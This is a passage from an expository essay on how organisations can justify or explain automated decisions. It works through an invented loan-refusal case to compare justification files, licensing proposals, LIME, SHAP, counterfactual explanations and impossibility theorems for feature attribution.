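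Managers can limit the weights without knowing them. They might require that more income never lowers a score and that more debt never raises it. If inputs are whole numbers, the toy network has 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible applicants, so the bank could check every one. With fifty inputs on the same scale there would be about 10^52, too many to check, so engineers would have to build the limit into the network, for instance by ruling out negative weights on every route from income to the score. The bank could then promise Ruth that a pay rise would never lower her score, even if nobody could tell her how the network had reached it.

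### The choices behind the model

People decided what the network should predict and which records it should learn from, and we can ask them for their reasons. In *Transparency as Design Publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) therefore propose that an organisation tell the public what its system is for, how it turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the system achieves it. They also want the organisation to provide evidence that it uses the same system for everybody. Malgieri and Pasquale report that the proposal involves both primary and constraining goals. A bank's primary goal might be to make profitable loans, while its constraining goals, such as privacy and fairness, come from law or ethics.

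Justifying a decision this way does not require tracing the network's computation. Loi and colleagues also conclude that if the goals are justifiable, and the system achieves them to a justifiable degree and is used consistently, every resulting decision is justified, even those that rest on a wrong prediction.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, want companies to defend much the same choices, but mainly to regulators. In their view, a bank is accountable only if it must justify its conduct to somebody who can punish it for a bad answer. They doubt that Ruth can do this, because people struggle to understand even simple disclosures and discrimination is often visible only to somebody who compares many decisions.

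They compare technical explanations of a model to a useless crash report. A driver wakes up in hospital, paralysed, and asks why he crashed. The report describes the forces that loosened his wheel and the molecules that broke in the bodywork. All of it is true, but he wants Ford to justify why the wheel came off a month after it serviced the car.

The example is an argument against giving technical detail, but it doesn't show that causes are unimportant. To judge Ford's answer, the driver would need to know whether a mechanic had left the wheel loose, which is still a causal question, but a more useful one. Similarly, Ruth has little use for a list of weights, but she may need to know whether a mistake in her file led to the refusal.

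Gillis and Simons also worry that technical explanations distract people. They imagine Facebook letting users change their recorded gender, location or interests to see how their News Feed changes. A user might learn that he sees certain posts because he is a white man from Wisconsin who likes cats. He would still not know why Facebook built the feed to reward engagement, and the explanation might lead him to stop asking.

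While Gillis and Simons write about private companies, Pamuk writes about governments in *Beyond Transparency* and wants officials to answer to the public. She lists five things somebody could justify: the individual decision, the decision rule, the quantity the system optimises, how engineers trained it to do so, and the system's effects on society. Most technical methods address only the first two. Pamuk thinks officials should concentrate on the other three, because the public can understand and argue about them even when the link between a particular input and output makes no intuitive sense.

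In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of the students it identified. Pamuk considers the effect of giving these students a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what changes to the inputs would have produced a different decision. It might tell a student that she would have kept her visa if she had left out two phrases. Other students could then protect themselves by avoiding those phrases, which would give the government more power over what they say. Pamuk would rather have officials disclose how they defined support for terrorism, which examples they trained the system on, and how many wrongful revocations they would accept to catch one real sympathiser.

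Pamuk's best evidence that the public can use such information comes from Britain. When the pandemic stopped A-level exams, the government used an algorithm to assign grades, based on each school's past results and its ranking of its own students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The algorithm broke no law, according to Pamuk. But once officials explained that they had designed it to prevent grade inflation, the public could connect that choice to the students it hurt. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts.

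Pamuk notes that this was not machine learning. That weakens the example, because people could follow how a fairly simple rule turned a policy into grades. With a deep network, somebody would have to train a second version with a different goal or different data and compare the results. This is also a causal experiment, but it tests the designers' choices rather than the network's internal steps.

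Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a machine learning tool to score reports of child mistreatment so that staff can decide which ones to investigate. The county published its methods and much of its data and paid for outside evaluations, but experts still disagree about whether the tool is biased against Black families and poor families. Pamuk blames this disagreement on the lack of a public justification from county officials. Officials should defend their goals in public, but only an analysis of outcomes can show whether the tool treats some families worse.

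### A licence before deployment

The officials Pamuk describes justify their choices after people have felt the consequences. Malgieri and Pasquale think this is often too late. They point to Replika, a companion chatbot that the Italian data protection authority restricted in 2023. By then some users depended on it emotionally, so the authority risked harming people whether it acted or not.

Malgieri and Pasquale have proposed that high-risk systems should be unlawful until the provider obtains a licence. A public authority would grant one only if the provider proved that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. These standards would come largely from the principles of the EU's data protection law. An employer, for example, would have to show that its hiring system did not collect information it did not need, such as whether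 an applicant might take maternity leave. The provider would also publish its justification, or a summary of it, so people could use it to contest decisions. Malgieri and Pasquale called the checks in the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, a "timid" version of this idea, partly because the documents would stay confidential.

A licence would cover a use rather than a technique. Researchers have found that people who search for information about Parkinson's disease tend to move the mouse with tremors too small for a person to notice. Under the proposal, a hospital could get a licence to use this pattern for early diagnosis, but a company could not get one to discriminate against people, however accurate its predictions were.

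The proposal changes who loses when nobody knows the cause. Suppose that neither Ruth nor the bank can tell whether the network uses postcodes as a *proxy* (a measurable stand-in) for race. Ruth loses if she has to prove discrimination, whereas the bank gets no licence if it has to prove there was none. Under the proposal, the bank would have to rule out the forbidden cause, but it would not have to trace the whole causal path.

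A licence based on tests from before deployment is weak evidence of how a system will behave years later, so Malgieri and Pasquale would also require audits and licence renewals. They accept that the standards bodies likely to do much of this work in Europe are not yet equipped to judge civil rights. They would start with the largest companies, but warn that a start-up can also build a dangerous system, such as one that scores students.

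### A justification file for Ruth's bank

Suppose the bank applies for such a licence. Gillis and Simons suggest that a regulator ask seven questions, covering the procedure's goals, the company policies that limit it, the outcome it predicts, the training data, the inputs and the role of human staff. The bank's file answers them and includes test results, with numbers invented for this example.

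- **Purpose:** to avoid loans that will not be repaid while refusing as few reliable borrowers as possible.
- **Test:** for a trial period the bank lent to 10,000 applicants whatever their score, because otherwise it would never learn which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Of these, 9,000 repaid and 1,000 defaulted. Half of the applicants belonged to group A and half to group B, and both groups repaid at the same rate.
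- **Standards, fixed before the test:** the system may refuse at most 10% of the reliable borrowers in either group, the two groups' rates may differ by at most 2 percentage points, and at most 4% of the loans it approves may default.

The network would have refused 810 of the 9,000 people who repaid and 700 of the 1,000 who defaulted. The bank compared the network with three alternatives.

| Option | Reliable borrowers refused | In group A | In group B | Approved loans that default | Verdict |
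|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without postcodes | 9% | 8% | 10% | 3.5% | Meets all standards |
| Network with postcodes | 8% | 5% | 11% | 3.5% | Fails on group B and on the gap |
| Scorecard with six rules | 12% | 12% | 12% | 3.6% | Refuses too many reliable borrowers |
| Lend to everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | Too many defaults |

Accuracy alone would not justify the bank's choice. The network without postcodes correctly classifies 8,190 people who repaid and 700 who defaulted, or 88.9% of applicants. Lending to everyone amounts to predicting that everybody will repay, which is right 90% of the time. The bank can defend the network only because it has decided that a default rate of 10% is unacceptable.

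The rejected alternatives show other choices the bank made. Adding postcodes would turn away 90 fewer reliable borrowers overall, but it would help group A and hurt group B. The scorecard treats the groups equally and its rules are short enough for applicants to follow, but it would turn away 270 more reliable borrowers than the chosen network. A critic might think rules that applicants can follow are worth turning away those additional borrowers. The scorecard would have passed if the bank had set its limit at 12%. Gillis and Simons mention a real team that fixed its performance target at 75% in advance and found it could cut the model's inputs from 18,000 to eight.

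A careful regulator would also notice how narrowly the network passed. Group B's 10% rate comes from 450 refusals among 4,500 reliable borrowers. With a sample that size, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9.1% to 10.9%, so the bank might be over its limit.

Now suppose that the network refuses Ruth and that she would have repaid. Mistakes like this make up more than half of the network's refusals, even though the system meets every standard in the file. In the trial, it would have refused 1,510 people, and 810 of them (54%) repaid. Reliable borrowers outnumber defaulters by nine to one, so refusing even a small share of them means refusing many people.

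Loi and colleagues would say that Ruth's refusal is still justified. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a just procedure can make its results just, and the bank applied the same procedure to her as to everyone else. This answer is reasonable if the bank had her facts right and nobody could have predicted better from them. The bank could honestly give Ruth this answer, though it will not console her much.

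A justification fails if the bank had the wrong facts. Suppose Ruth's debts of 6 in the toy network include a loan she has already paid off, and the correct figure is 3, which is low enough for the bank to approve her application. A regulator who sees only the totals would not find this error, but Ruth could recognize it immediately if the bank showed her its entries.

To find out whether the error mattered, the bank has to correct the entry and rerun the application. If the correct figure had been 4, her score would still have been 0 and the bank would have refused her. So even a deployer with an excellent file needs a small piece of causal explanation to handle an individual complaint.

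### Reasons the applicant can accept

Ruth might accept that the bank has a good file and still find its letter unconvincing. Henin and Le Métayer developed Algocate, a system in which people can question a decision and the deployer has to defend it by citing a norm. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in this style. A lender refuses an applicant because her debts are above 45% of her income, the limit in its credit policy. She objects that she has just found a permanent job. The lender replies that the limit protects borrowers from taking on too much debt and has to be the same for everyone.

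Tajouri and colleagues do not think that citing a norm is enough, or even always necessary. They hold that a justification succeeds when the person who receives it can endorse the reasons after thinking them over, even if the decision went against her. Drawing on the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Chaïm Perelman, they distinguish four ways in which the bank might try to persuade Ruth:

- **Technical:** its model meets scientific standards.
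- **Norm-oriented:** its decision complies with a legal or moral norm.
- **Expressive:** its decision reflects values that Ruth shares, such as protecting people from debts they cannot carry.
- **Communicative:** it discusses the decision with her, and each side responds to the other's arguments.

A norm-oriented justification may cite a norm that played no part in the system's design, just as a normative reason need not have motivated anyone. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the danger with an employer whose software rejects everyone who lives outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The employer says that it hires locally to support the community, but this admirable-sounding reason may hide a wish to keep out poorer or ethnic minority applicants. People may accept such a reason because it is good or only because they don't know the real one.

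Their main case is university admission in France. The national system combines a matching algorithm with selection by individual universities. It does not use deep learning, so its problems cannot be caused by the complexity of a neural network.

Apart from the selective *grandes écoles*, French higher education was traditionally open to all. In 2009 the state introduced a national platform called APB, on which applicants ranked up to 24 choices. Popular subjects such as medicine, law, psychology and sport often had too many equally good candidates, and universities drew lots among them. In December 2017 France's highest administrative court pointed out that these lotteries had no legal basis. A law of March 2018 replaced APB with Parcoursup, where applicants list up to ten choices without ranking them.

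Parcoursup uses the Gale–Shapley matching algorithm. Roughly, each course offers its places to the applicants at the top of its list, and when someone turns down a place, it goes to the next person. An applicant's result therefore depends heavily on where each course ranks her. Some universities rank applicants by hand and others use their own algorithms, and the criteria can differ even between departments of the same university.

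Rejected applicants can appeal to a regional commission, which receives 23,000 to 25,000 appeals a year. They can also write to the university. A single department may get 500 to 1,000 such requests, and staff often answer them with standard letters. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called the platform unfair.

Tajouri and colleagues find that all four kinds of justification fail here. The education ministry presents its algorithm as technically better and fairer than the old one, but applicants want to know whether a particular course is a sensible choice for them. The ministry also says the system complies with the law. Most rejected applicants don't dispute this, but they believe a good student deserves a place on the course she wants. Officials value the efficient matching of students to places, while families complain that a machine has judged their children and that staff hide behind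 it. Applicants who hope to make their case to a person rarely can.

The paper concludes that universities should find ways to hold a real dialogue with applicants, though it notes that staff are already short of time. At fifteen minutes each, 1,000 replies would take 250 hours. The paper also gives no evidence that dialogue would work, since it describes a system without dialogue and does not compare it with one that has it. Any argument also has limits when a course has more good applicants than places. A student who believes that good grades entitle her to a place may reject every honest reason for refusing her, even though the refusal could be fair.

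Some refusals at master's level have a different problem. Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, whose book *Contester Parcoursup* (2024) supplies much of the evidence, say that regulations forbid universities to select master's students by grades. The director of a law programme told them that in practice selection is based on grades. The admissions platform for master's courses records that a rejected applicant's level was "satisfactory" and that those admitted were "excellent", which is supposed to justify the refusal.

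A student with a very respectable record applied for a master's in notarial law. She wanted to become a notary and had done internships in the profession, and when the university rejected her, she felt that none of this had counted. To challenge the refusal, she needed to know whether her grades had caused it, and discussing the word "satisfactory" with staff would not have helped her.

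## What post-hoc explanations compute and what has been proved about their limits

If a deep network had rejected the applicant for notarial law, the usual way to find out whether her grades caused the rejection would have been a post-hoc explanation. Babic and colleagues' second premise is that such explanations do not recover the cause. Whether this premise is true depends on the question being asked, as a small example shows.

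Suppose the bank replaces its toy network with one that uses only Ruth's debts and income. The new network returns a refusal score between 0 and 1, so a high score is now bad for her, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The bank picks a reference applicant, an ordinary borrower with smaller debts and a higher income than Ruth. It then runs the network on copies of Ruth's application, replacing her debts, her income or both with the reference applicant's.

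| Debts | Income | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 0.2 |
| Ruth's | Reference | 0.3 |
| Reference | Ruth's | 0.4 |
| Ruth's | Ruth's | 0.9 |

Ruth's debts alone add 0.1 to the reference score, and her income alone adds 0.2. Together they add 0.7, so 0.4 of the rise comes from the combination. Much of the difficulty with post-hoc explanations comes from deciding how to attribute that 0.4.

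### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It fits a simple model around a single case, in four steps:

1. Make many copies of Ruth's application and change some of the entries in each.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to her real application.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's scores and report its coefficients.

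In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

*L* + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)]².

Here *f* is the network, *z* is one of the copies, and π(*z*) is that copy's weight. The simplified description *z′* has a 1 for each entry that is still Ruth's and a 0 for each entry LIME changed. Ω(*g*) penalizes the complexity of *g*, which can be measured by its number of coefficients, for example.

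If the four rows of the table are the copies and all have the same weight, the best fit gives Ruth's debts a coefficient of 0.3 and her income 0.4, and it misses every row by 0.1. If the copy with both entries reset gets almost no weight, because it is the least like Ruth, the coefficients come close to 0.5 and 0.6, even though the network is the same. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, point out that mathematics alone does not determine the weights, the penalty or the measure of error, so somebody has to choose them.

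The closer fit is accurate near Ruth but poor elsewhere. It predicts a score of −0.2 for the reference applicant, whose actual score is 0.2. It also predicts that resetting debts like Ruth's lowers the score by 0.5, which is true at her income, but at the reference income the drop is only 0.1. Someone who used Ruth's explanation to plan their own application could pay off a large debt for very little benefit.

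### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players according to what each contributes. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the profit is the gap between Ruth's score and the reference score.

SHAP starts with the reference applicant and switches the entries to Ruth's one at a time, in every possible order. If debts come first, they add 0.1 and income then adds 0.6. If income comes first, it adds 0.2 and debts then add 0.5. The averages are

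- debts: (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3
- income: (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4

and they sum to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

For *n* inputs, the attribution of input *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*. The value *v*(*S*) is the average score when the inputs in *S* are Ruth's and the rest come from a *baseline*, which is either the reference applicant or a population of reference applicants. Fifty inputs produce far too many sets to run, so software runs a sample of them.

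These numbers can differ from the effect of changing each input. Replacing Ruth's income with the reference income would lower her score by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, and the bank would approve her loan. If she took the 0.4 for her income as the effect of that change, she would expect a score of 0.5 and a rejection. Similarly, resetting her debts would lower the score by 0.5, not 0.3.

SHAP splits the 0.4 that the two inputs contribute jointly evenly between them, whereas resetting either input removes all of it. The two resets have effects of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1, so no method whose numbers must sum to 0.7 can report both.

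Tajouri and colleagues give a typical SHAP explanation for a credit score. An applicant starts at 0.4, the average for the dataset. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which makes 0.8, and the lender refuses her. They conclude that the defaults and the low income mainly drove the decision. But these figures don't determine what she would have scored without the defaults. Subtracting 0.3 gives 0.5, but if the defaults interact with her income, the score could be well below that.

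### The baseline

The bank chose the reference applicant, and a different choice would have changed Ruth's explanation. If the bank had compared her with someone who had her income but the original reference applicant's debts, income would have received an attribution of zero, because the two incomes would have been the same.

| Whom the bank compares Ruth with | Debts | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
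| The reference applicant | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Someone with her income and the reference debts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Someone with her debts and the reference income | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| An equal mix of the first two | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Every row is a correct calculation about the same network and the same refusal. The bank could name income as the main reason by using the reference applicant, or debts by using the mix. An input can also make a difference even when its attribution is zero. In the second row, income has an attribution of zero, yet resetting it to the reference level would get Ruth the loan.

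Researchers made this inference about real patients in a study of who should be eligible for cancer trials, cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). They took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. That could be true, but the values do not establish it.

When inputs are correlated, SHAP's results also depend on how it fills in missing entries. *Interventional* SHAP, the common version, fills them in from the baseline without regard to the entries it keeps. *Observational* SHAP fills them in from people who share the known entries. Suppose a network receives postcodes but ignores them and scores only income: 0.9 if it is low, 0.2 if it is high. Half the applicants have low incomes, and they all live in one postcode, where no other applicants live. For one of them, interventional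 SHAP assigns 0.35 to income and 0 to the postcode. Observational SHAP assigns 0.175 to each, because the postcode reveals the income. The observational result could mislead a regulator into thinking that the network uses postcodes, but it might be useful to someone who wants to know which inputs carry information about income.

*Integrated gradients* is a related method for networks whose score changes smoothly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its formula as

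IG(*i*) = (*x*(*i*) − *x′*(*i*)) × ∫ ∂*f*/∂*x*(*i*) dα,

where *x* is Ruth's application, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them. The method averages the slope of the score along that line and multiplies it by the distance. These attributions also sum to the difference between the two scores.

To apply integrated gradients to Ruth's loan, let *d* (debts) and *i* (income) run from 0 (the reference value) to 1 (Ruth's value), and let the score be 0.2 + 0.1*d* + 0.2*i* + 0.4*di*, which matches all four rows of the first table. Integrated gradients gives debts 0.3 and income 0.4, as SHAP does. The slopes at Ruth's own values, which are simpler to calculate, are 0.5 and 0.6. In this example, they equal the real effects of resetting debts and income.

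### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a different kind of answer in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The bank looks for a small change *v* to Ruth's application *x* that would reverse the decision:

minimise the size of *v*, subject to decision(*x* + *v*) ≠ decision(*x*).

Two counterfactual explanations of Ruth's refusal follow from the table. She would have scored 0.3 with the reference income and her own debts, and 0.4 with her own income and the reference debts. Either change would have got her the loan, so both explanations are correct.

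Which change is smaller depends on how the bank compares a pound of debt with a pound of income. If the bank mentions only income, Ruth may look for a second job when paying off her car would have been easier. The counterfactual also holds every other entry fixed, so if she has to change employers to earn more, a network that uses time in the job could refuse her again.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the smallest change of any kind that reverses the decision, so a refused applicant would learn that no smaller change would get her accepted. A weak counterfactual is any application with the opposite result. Practical software produces weak counterfactuals, because it searches for a reversal near the original application without proving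 that it has found the smallest change.

Ruth cannot tell from a weak counterfactual whether half the rise in income would have been enough or, in principle, even whether a larger rise would work. If the bank's engineers had built the network so that more income never counts against an applicant, the bank could confirm that a larger rise would work.

### The impossibility theorem

The loan is one invented case, and a defender of SHAP could call it unlucky. Bilodeau and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, proved a general result about attribution methods with two properties:

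- **Complete:** the attributions sum to *f*(*x*) minus the average score over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the network's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. People often count these as points in the methods' favour.

The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around Ruth's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about. The networks under consideration must be varied enough that, whatever the score does near Ruth's value, some possible network matches it exactly there and follows a couple of straight-line pieces further away. Networks that turn negative sums into zero, like the one in the first section, meet this condition once they are moderately large.

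An example with one input shows the idea behind the proof. Ruth's income is 4, the baseline income is 8, and she wants to know whether a small raise would lower her refusal score. Her score may come from either of these networks, whose outputs follow straight lines between the points.

| Income | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Ruth) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

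A raise to 5 would help her under network A and hurt her under network B. Completeness forces income's attribution to be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 in both cases, so she can't use it to tell the networks apart. Adding inputs that both networks ignore doesn't help, because the two properties together give those inputs zero attribution and income still gets 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such a pair exists for any two ways the score could behave near Ruth's value. Let Ruth use any rule she likes to turn attributions into a yes or a no, even one that involves tossing a coin. Her *specificity* is the chance that she correctly answers yes, in the worst case among the networks where yes is right. Her *sensitivity* is the chance that she correctly answers no, in the worst case among those where no is right. The theorem is that

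specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss gives her 50% on each, and always answering yes gives her 100% and 0%, so both reach the limit. The same holds when someone wants to know whether a network reacts at all to an input it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

This result covers the worst case, and training may rarely produce networks like B. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this possibility with a simple family of models, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at *x* = 1 disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. In most of their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing.

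The attributions are correct despite the theorem, since 0.5 is the difference between the two scores. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who knows more about the network than its attributions. If Ruth knows that more income can never increase her refusal score, she can rule out network B. But then she already knows which way a raise could move the score without looking at any attribution.

The common attribution methods all still recover each input's effect when the model is linear. For a small enough change to Ruth's values, the slope of the network's output at those values is reliable, unlike SHAP and integrated gradients, which depend on a distant baseline. For larger changes, one can run the network repeatedly on altered copies of her data.

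Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes if the score can change by at most *L* for each unit of the input. They wanted to detect a change of at least ε in the score within a distance δ of the original value. With *n* random runs, the test never raises a false alarm, and it catches a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ.

If *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs have a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of catching an effect of a single input. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated that for ten inputs that may matter jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach is practical for a narrow question but infeasible for describing a whole network.

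### How much one explanation reveals

Later work extends the negative results beyond complete and linear methods. Günther and colleagues ask how much someone can learn about a network from a single explanation. They start with every function the network might be that gives Ruth her score, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this narrowing reduces the set's *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well its functions can fit random labels.

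By this measure, the slope at Ruth's values is uninformative if the network could be any differentiable function. Weak counterfactuals are also uninformative, because a flexible function can pass through one more point and still take any values elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which sort cases through a chain of yes-or-no questions. The proof uses the fact that Ruth's SHAP values depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of applicants, real or imaginary, who share at least one exact entry with her. A deep enough tree can give everyone else any scores.

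The results change when the function must be simple or the explanation includes more information. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. A slope is informative if there are limits on how steep the function can be and how quickly its slope can change. It is also informative if the developer guarantees that the slope stays roughly the same throughout a region around Ruth. A strong counterfactual is informative even for very flexible functions, because it rules out any reversal of the decision closer to Ruth.

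Günther and colleagues add that collecting many uninformative explanations doesn't help. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' result that enough runs can settle a question, because that result assumes a limit on how fast the score can change. Without such a limit, a network could behave quite differently between any two copies that the bank tests. A bank that wants to draw conclusions from a set of test runs therefore has to establish a limit, for instance by building it into the network.

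Another extension, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), concerns retraining when two inputs are strongly correlated, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. Training with a different random seed can produce an equally good model that relies more on the other input, so a ranking of inputs that is faithful to each model has to change between them. In the paper's credit example, a bank that retrained its model twenty times could find that income was the top factor in about half the versions and the debt-to-income ratio in the rest. The paper reports this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

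This preprint calls for some caution because it misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. Its short central argument does not depend on that mistake. As Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, however, the argument doesn't show that SHAP made an error, because the retrained models may really work differently. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This produces a steadier ranking, but Ruth's refusal came from one model, which the average may not describe.

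### The "bait and switch"

Babic and Cohen criticised post-hoc explanations three years before they and a co-author made the four-premise argument for justification. A Canadian bill, C-27, would have required organisations to tell people the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen argue that a LIME or SHAP explanation instead describes a second model, built to imitate the one that made the decision. If the second model matched the original on every input, the organisation could use it in place of the original.

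Their main example is an invented law school that admits students on a test score and a college grade average. Among 150 students, a linear model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, and the explanation approximates it with a straight line, which fits well for applicants near the middle. For an applicant with a test score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. If she relied on the explanation, she could raise her average to 3.0, reapply and be rejected again.

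LIME would fit a new line for that applicant, so she would not normally get one fitted to somebody else. Babic and Cohen reply that this makes matters worse, and they call such explanations "insincere by design". In their view, if the school gives different applicants different lines, and no single line is consistent with all its decisions, it has misled at least one applicant about the rule.

A school can give applicants different explanations without being insincere. In the toy network from the first section, extra income helped some applicants more than others, so even perfectly accurate explanations would differ between them. The school misleads applicants if it presents a local line as the rule for everybody, but it could honestly present the line as an approximation near one applicant's values.

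Babic and Cohen also compare these methods to a court clerk who is asked why a judge denied someone parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had a high school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of one as the reason. He could as easily have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts. According to Babic and Cohen, an explanation algorithm, like the clerk, cannot tell the reason for a decision from a feature that happens to correlate with it.

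The comparison is unfair to LIME and interventional SHAP, because they rerun the network with changed inputs, while the clerk can only look at past decisions. If the network received T-shirt colours and ignored them, changing the colour would leave every score the same, and interventional SHAP would give colour zero. The clerk is much more like observational SHAP, which gave a share to a postcode that the network ignored. So the common methods contain causal information about the inputs, but they lose some of it when they compress the results into one number for each input.

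Babic and Cohen are more convincing about why people want the real cause. Hadfield argued that a bank only needs to give a legitimate reason. Babic and Cohen answer with an example of two navy pilots, one of whom follows the other and has to anticipate when the leader will slow down. The leader slows because of thick cloud but says that the gap between them had grown too wide, which would also have been a good reason. The next time they meet cloud, the follower does not slow down, and they may crash. The example is still a good objection to their later argument for justification, at least for anyone who, like Ruth, has to decide what to do next.

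In 2023 they already preferred interpretable models, though not in every setting. They did not expect human judges to give the real factors behind their decisions, because judges may not know their own motives. An organisation, however, can choose a model whose workings people can follow. They tentatively suggested banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake.

### Asking a narrower question

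The natural defence of post-hoc methods is that an explanation of Ruth's refusal only has to be about that refusal. Günther and colleagues consider this objection to their framework and reply that they want to judge methods, not single explanations. They add that every practical method also examines the network's behaviour in other cases, so an explanation inevitably carries some information about those cases.

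That is a good reason for an auditor to distrust a method as a guide to the whole network, but a weaker reason for Ruth to reject a particular answer. Suppose she asks whether this network would have approved her with the reference debts and everything else unchanged. The bank runs one copy, gets 0.4 and answers yes. The answer is uninformative by Günther and colleagues' measure, because it leaves almost everything about the network undetermined. But it is true, the bank can prove it, and it is a causal explanation of the refusal.

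Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend stating the task precisely and then testing it directly. Babic and Cohen also allow for this, saying in a footnote that letting people run a model on different inputs can have limited benefits and that they are criticizing methods like LIME. Their second premise therefore holds for the whole causal path, and for attributions that people read as effects, but not for a direct test of a stated change.

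This works only if the question is specific. Ruth can find out whether lower debts would have got her the loan if she says how much lower. But nobody can identify the main reason for the decision without first choosing a baseline and a way to divide the combined 0.4, and the Canadian bill's "principal factors" would have raised the same difficulty. If the bank chooses the question, it can choose one that makes it look good. For example, it could tell every applicant about income and never test postcodes.

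The bank could avoid that suspicion by testing every reset of one or two inputs. A network with 50 inputs has 50 single resets and 1,225 pairs, few enough to test for every refused applicant. The bank could then tell Ruth which resets would have got her the loan, and an auditor could check whether any of them involved her postcode.

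## Tests of whether explanations and justifications match the model

Worst-case proofs don't show how well explanation methods work on the networks that people actually train. This is hard to test because researchers seldom know how much each input really contributed. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that most metrics therefore give only a rough comparison of methods. Researchers have worked around the problem in several ways, such as scrambling the network or inventing the rule it has to learn.

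### Heat maps from a scrambled network

An explanation of a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove the output. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the layers nearest the output. At each step they compared a photograph's new heat map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained smaller networks until these had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. A useful heat map should look different for these networks than for networks trained on the correct labels.

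The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The plain gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. In its map of one photograph, a viewer could still make out the bird after several rounds of scrambling, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, were soon unrelated to the original signs. Someone who judges heat maps by eye could easily take the visible bird as evidence that the map explains the network.

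Some of the failures may be due to the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit on a blank background is the only thing to highlight, so a good method might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks with a known right answer. In one, each image combined photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation passed this time, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one.

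Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method cannot explain a model if its output does not depend on that model. They worry that the check is too weak to show which of the remaining methods is better. Researchers continue to use the check for new image models, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the network in some way.

### Methods that disagree with each other

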